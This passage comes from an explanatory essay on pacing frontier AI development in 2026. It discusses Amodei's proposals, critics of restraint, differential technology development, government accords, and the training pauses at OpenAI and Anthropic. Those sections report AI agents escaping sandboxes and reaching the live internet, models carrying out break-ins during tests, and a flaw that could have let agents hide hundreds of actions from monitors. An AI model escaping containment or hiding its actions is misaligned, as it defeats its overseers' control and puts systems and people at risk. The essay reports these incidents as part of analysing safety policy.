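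That answer supports stopping development as much as slowing it. If researchers can learn so much from current models, they could study them for years without training a better one. Belrose's side could reply that these lessons may not apply to far more capable systems. Nobody can test that in advance, which makes it one of the main points of disagreement between Amodei and Häggström.

### Lives lost to delay

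Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, each year of delay would mean many deaths.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of disaster to save more lives than it lost. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a better model would prevent one death in ten as soon as it arrived, and that companies delay it by eighteen months. The delay would lead to about 9 million deaths, or 0.11 per cent of the 8 billion people now alive. If it lowered the chance of an AI disaster that kills everybody by more than 0.11 percentage points, it would save more lives on average than it lost, even without counting future generations. If it only let rivals catch up, the 9 million deaths would bring no benefit.

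One death in ten is probably too high for the first years of a delay, because discoveries take time to get through drug trials and into hospitals, and doctors could continue using existing models. But if AI could stop ageing, as Bostrom's models assume, the lost benefit would be far larger.

### Who gains from restraint

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing AI development would help Anthropic and other big companies, because only they could afford to meet the rules. The article also questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that the evaluator METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, who is Dario Amodei's sister. Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it.

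Dave Karpf, who studies how technology companies present themselves, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving the remedy to the industry when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) answers in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors get results because a government can impose serious penalties on banks. His objection is compatible with slowing AI down, but not with letting AI companies decide how.

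Companies have tried to shape the rules. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published a complete plan for federal regulation in June, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, while the federal government was still looking for an approach.

If every company slows down by the same amount, the leader keeps its place, but if only the leader slows down, it loses part of its lead. Self-interest therefore explains the call for common rules better than it explains a delay that a company imposes on itself. Amodei's November proposals also answer some of the criticism. The law he outlined would be mandatory, would let the government block a dangerous model, would leave smaller companies alone and would not protect anyone from lawsuits. If anything, a rule that bound only the largest companies would help their smaller competitors.

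Evaluators already have less access than they were promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators an employee's full access, because both want to protect their trade secrets. He also doubts that audits will have much effect unless somebody can act on the results.

### Resilience and the case against restriction

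The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that AI needs exceptional restraint. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity, which took decades to change factories. They distinguish between better AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and people's adoption of those products. They expect adoption to be slow wherever mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to adapt. They doubt that controls inside a model can do much to prevent misuse, because a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is honest. Spam filters and browser warnings can stop fraud later, when more context is available.

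They recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit damage and recover from it. They also argue that restricting AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because a single failure could then affect everyone.

Resilience measures such as backups and spare capacity help even with dangers that nobody has imagined, whereas the precautionary principle applies only after somebody has thought of a harm. But resilience requires a society that is still able to recover, and it would have done little to repair the ozone layer quickly.

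The events of 2026 support both sides. OpenAI's agents got out partly through ordinary security failures, which a company can fix without slowing its research. But AI companies adopted AI in their own research quickly, not over decades. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, which suggests that defences are not keeping up.

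The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, rejects precaution more generally. In its *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin propose an "innovation principle", under which governments let a technology go ahead by default and deal with problems through existing law and narrow rules. This approach works for problems that people can correct afterwards, so the disagreement is about whether the worst AI failures could be corrected.

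Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, relies on each company to judge whether to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports him implying that the industry does not need to slow down together, since Meta had already delayed one of its own models. This view is vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, because the company that most underestimates the danger would set the pace. Amodei similarly argues that a single company outside the rules could endanger everybody.

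### Speeding up protection

Some people who find a general slowdown unrealistic or harmful favour differential technological development, an idea Bostrom introduced in 2002. It means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. *Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, describes three kinds of protective technology. The first makes a dangerous technology safer, as the weakened bacteria of the 1970s did for genetic engineering. The second defends against it, as vaccines do against viruses, and the third replaces it, as newer refrigerants replaced CFCs.

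Suppose that AI agents able to take over large parts of the internet are three years away and the safeguards against them are five years away, leaving a dangerous period of two years. If more money and staff made work on the safeguards go a third faster, they would arrive after 3.75 years and the dangerous period would shrink to nine months. If companies also delayed the agents by one year, the safeguards would arrive first. The delay alone would still leave one dangerous year.

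The approach does not require anyone to agree to stop, and it does relatively little harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary, because society has wasted some money on security but has not gone without a useful technology. The main difficulty is separating protective research from dangerous research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so companies will build more capable versions sooner. An AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, whether they want to fix the flaws or exploit them.

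Amodei's waiting period is a simple application of the idea. A company could use its new model immediately for safety research but would have to wait before using it to build a more capable successor. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and plans to move more than 100 others. The company will still have to decide which work counts as safety, and outsiders may find those decisions hard to check.

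### The partial pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work in 2026.

| Company and period | What came before it | What stopped | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the training, and until 28 August for the large run |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins by its own models during badly configured tests | Outside hacking tests and the riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
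| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Trial-and-error training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| Anthropic, from November | No incident, according to Amodei | The first large training stage of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported OpenAI's August pause, which came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for testing models. OpenAI also moved resources towards safety.

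The September pause is the best documented. OpenAI tested its defences by setting teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's admission that some agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that attackers could have exploited. Unlike the American pause on gain-of-function research, this one produced information quickly, because the company could attack its own systems and observe the results.

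OpenAI itself judged when the work was safe to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in an earlier review, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause had come at a "real competitive cost". Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* notes that by 19 November OpenAI had nevertheless released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic had recently released Claude Fable 5.2.

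Anthropic's later delay was still in effect in early December, and Amodei has promised to extend it if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems, and has separately paused the general release of new frontier models. It is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, which is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everybody. According to Diario TI, he presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

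UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out that Anthropic's continuing smaller-scale research will make up for part of the delay. It also notes that the company had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, eleven days before the essay appeared.

Lifland and his colleagues put numbers on these measures with a model of how AI research might become automatic:

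| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The calculation generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The six-week training delay does much less, putting off dangerous capabilities by an estimated two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues and the company can begin the postponed training with better methods. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. These estimates are uncertain and come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. But even if the true effect of the training delay were ten times larger, it would still be under five weeks.

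Häggström similarly argues that if AI took six more generations of models to reach a catastrophic level, the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Supporters could reply that a small experiment teaches a company how to run a longer wait, and Lifland agrees that such practice is useful.

### What governments have agreed

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its terms include internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It does not require anyone to slow down, so it meets part of Amodei's first step and none of the second.

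Trump has not changed his mind about limits on AI. La Nación's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes his September post, in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Congress had a draft AI bill from members of both parties in June, but at the end of November Amodei was still outlining what a federal law might contain.

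The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel would be useful if an escaped system crossed borders, since each government could tell the other that it was not an attack. The agreement doesn't limit what either country may build.

Britain wants something stronger. Burnham hopes that the G20, a group of the largest economies, will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, with principles of human control, openness and independent checks. He concedes that the world can't wait until then to act. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is putting off its own legislation because it wants international agreement first, despite pressure from Parliament. Waiting for agreement lets other countries block British precautions, although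 a British law alone would have little effect on companies in California.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. One official with knowledge of the talks spoke of building something like a "coalition of the willing", because the American government resists international regulation, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report. Few people know what form such a compact would take. Burnham is likely to begin with private talks and avoid any substantial move when he takes over the G20 from Trump in Miami in December.
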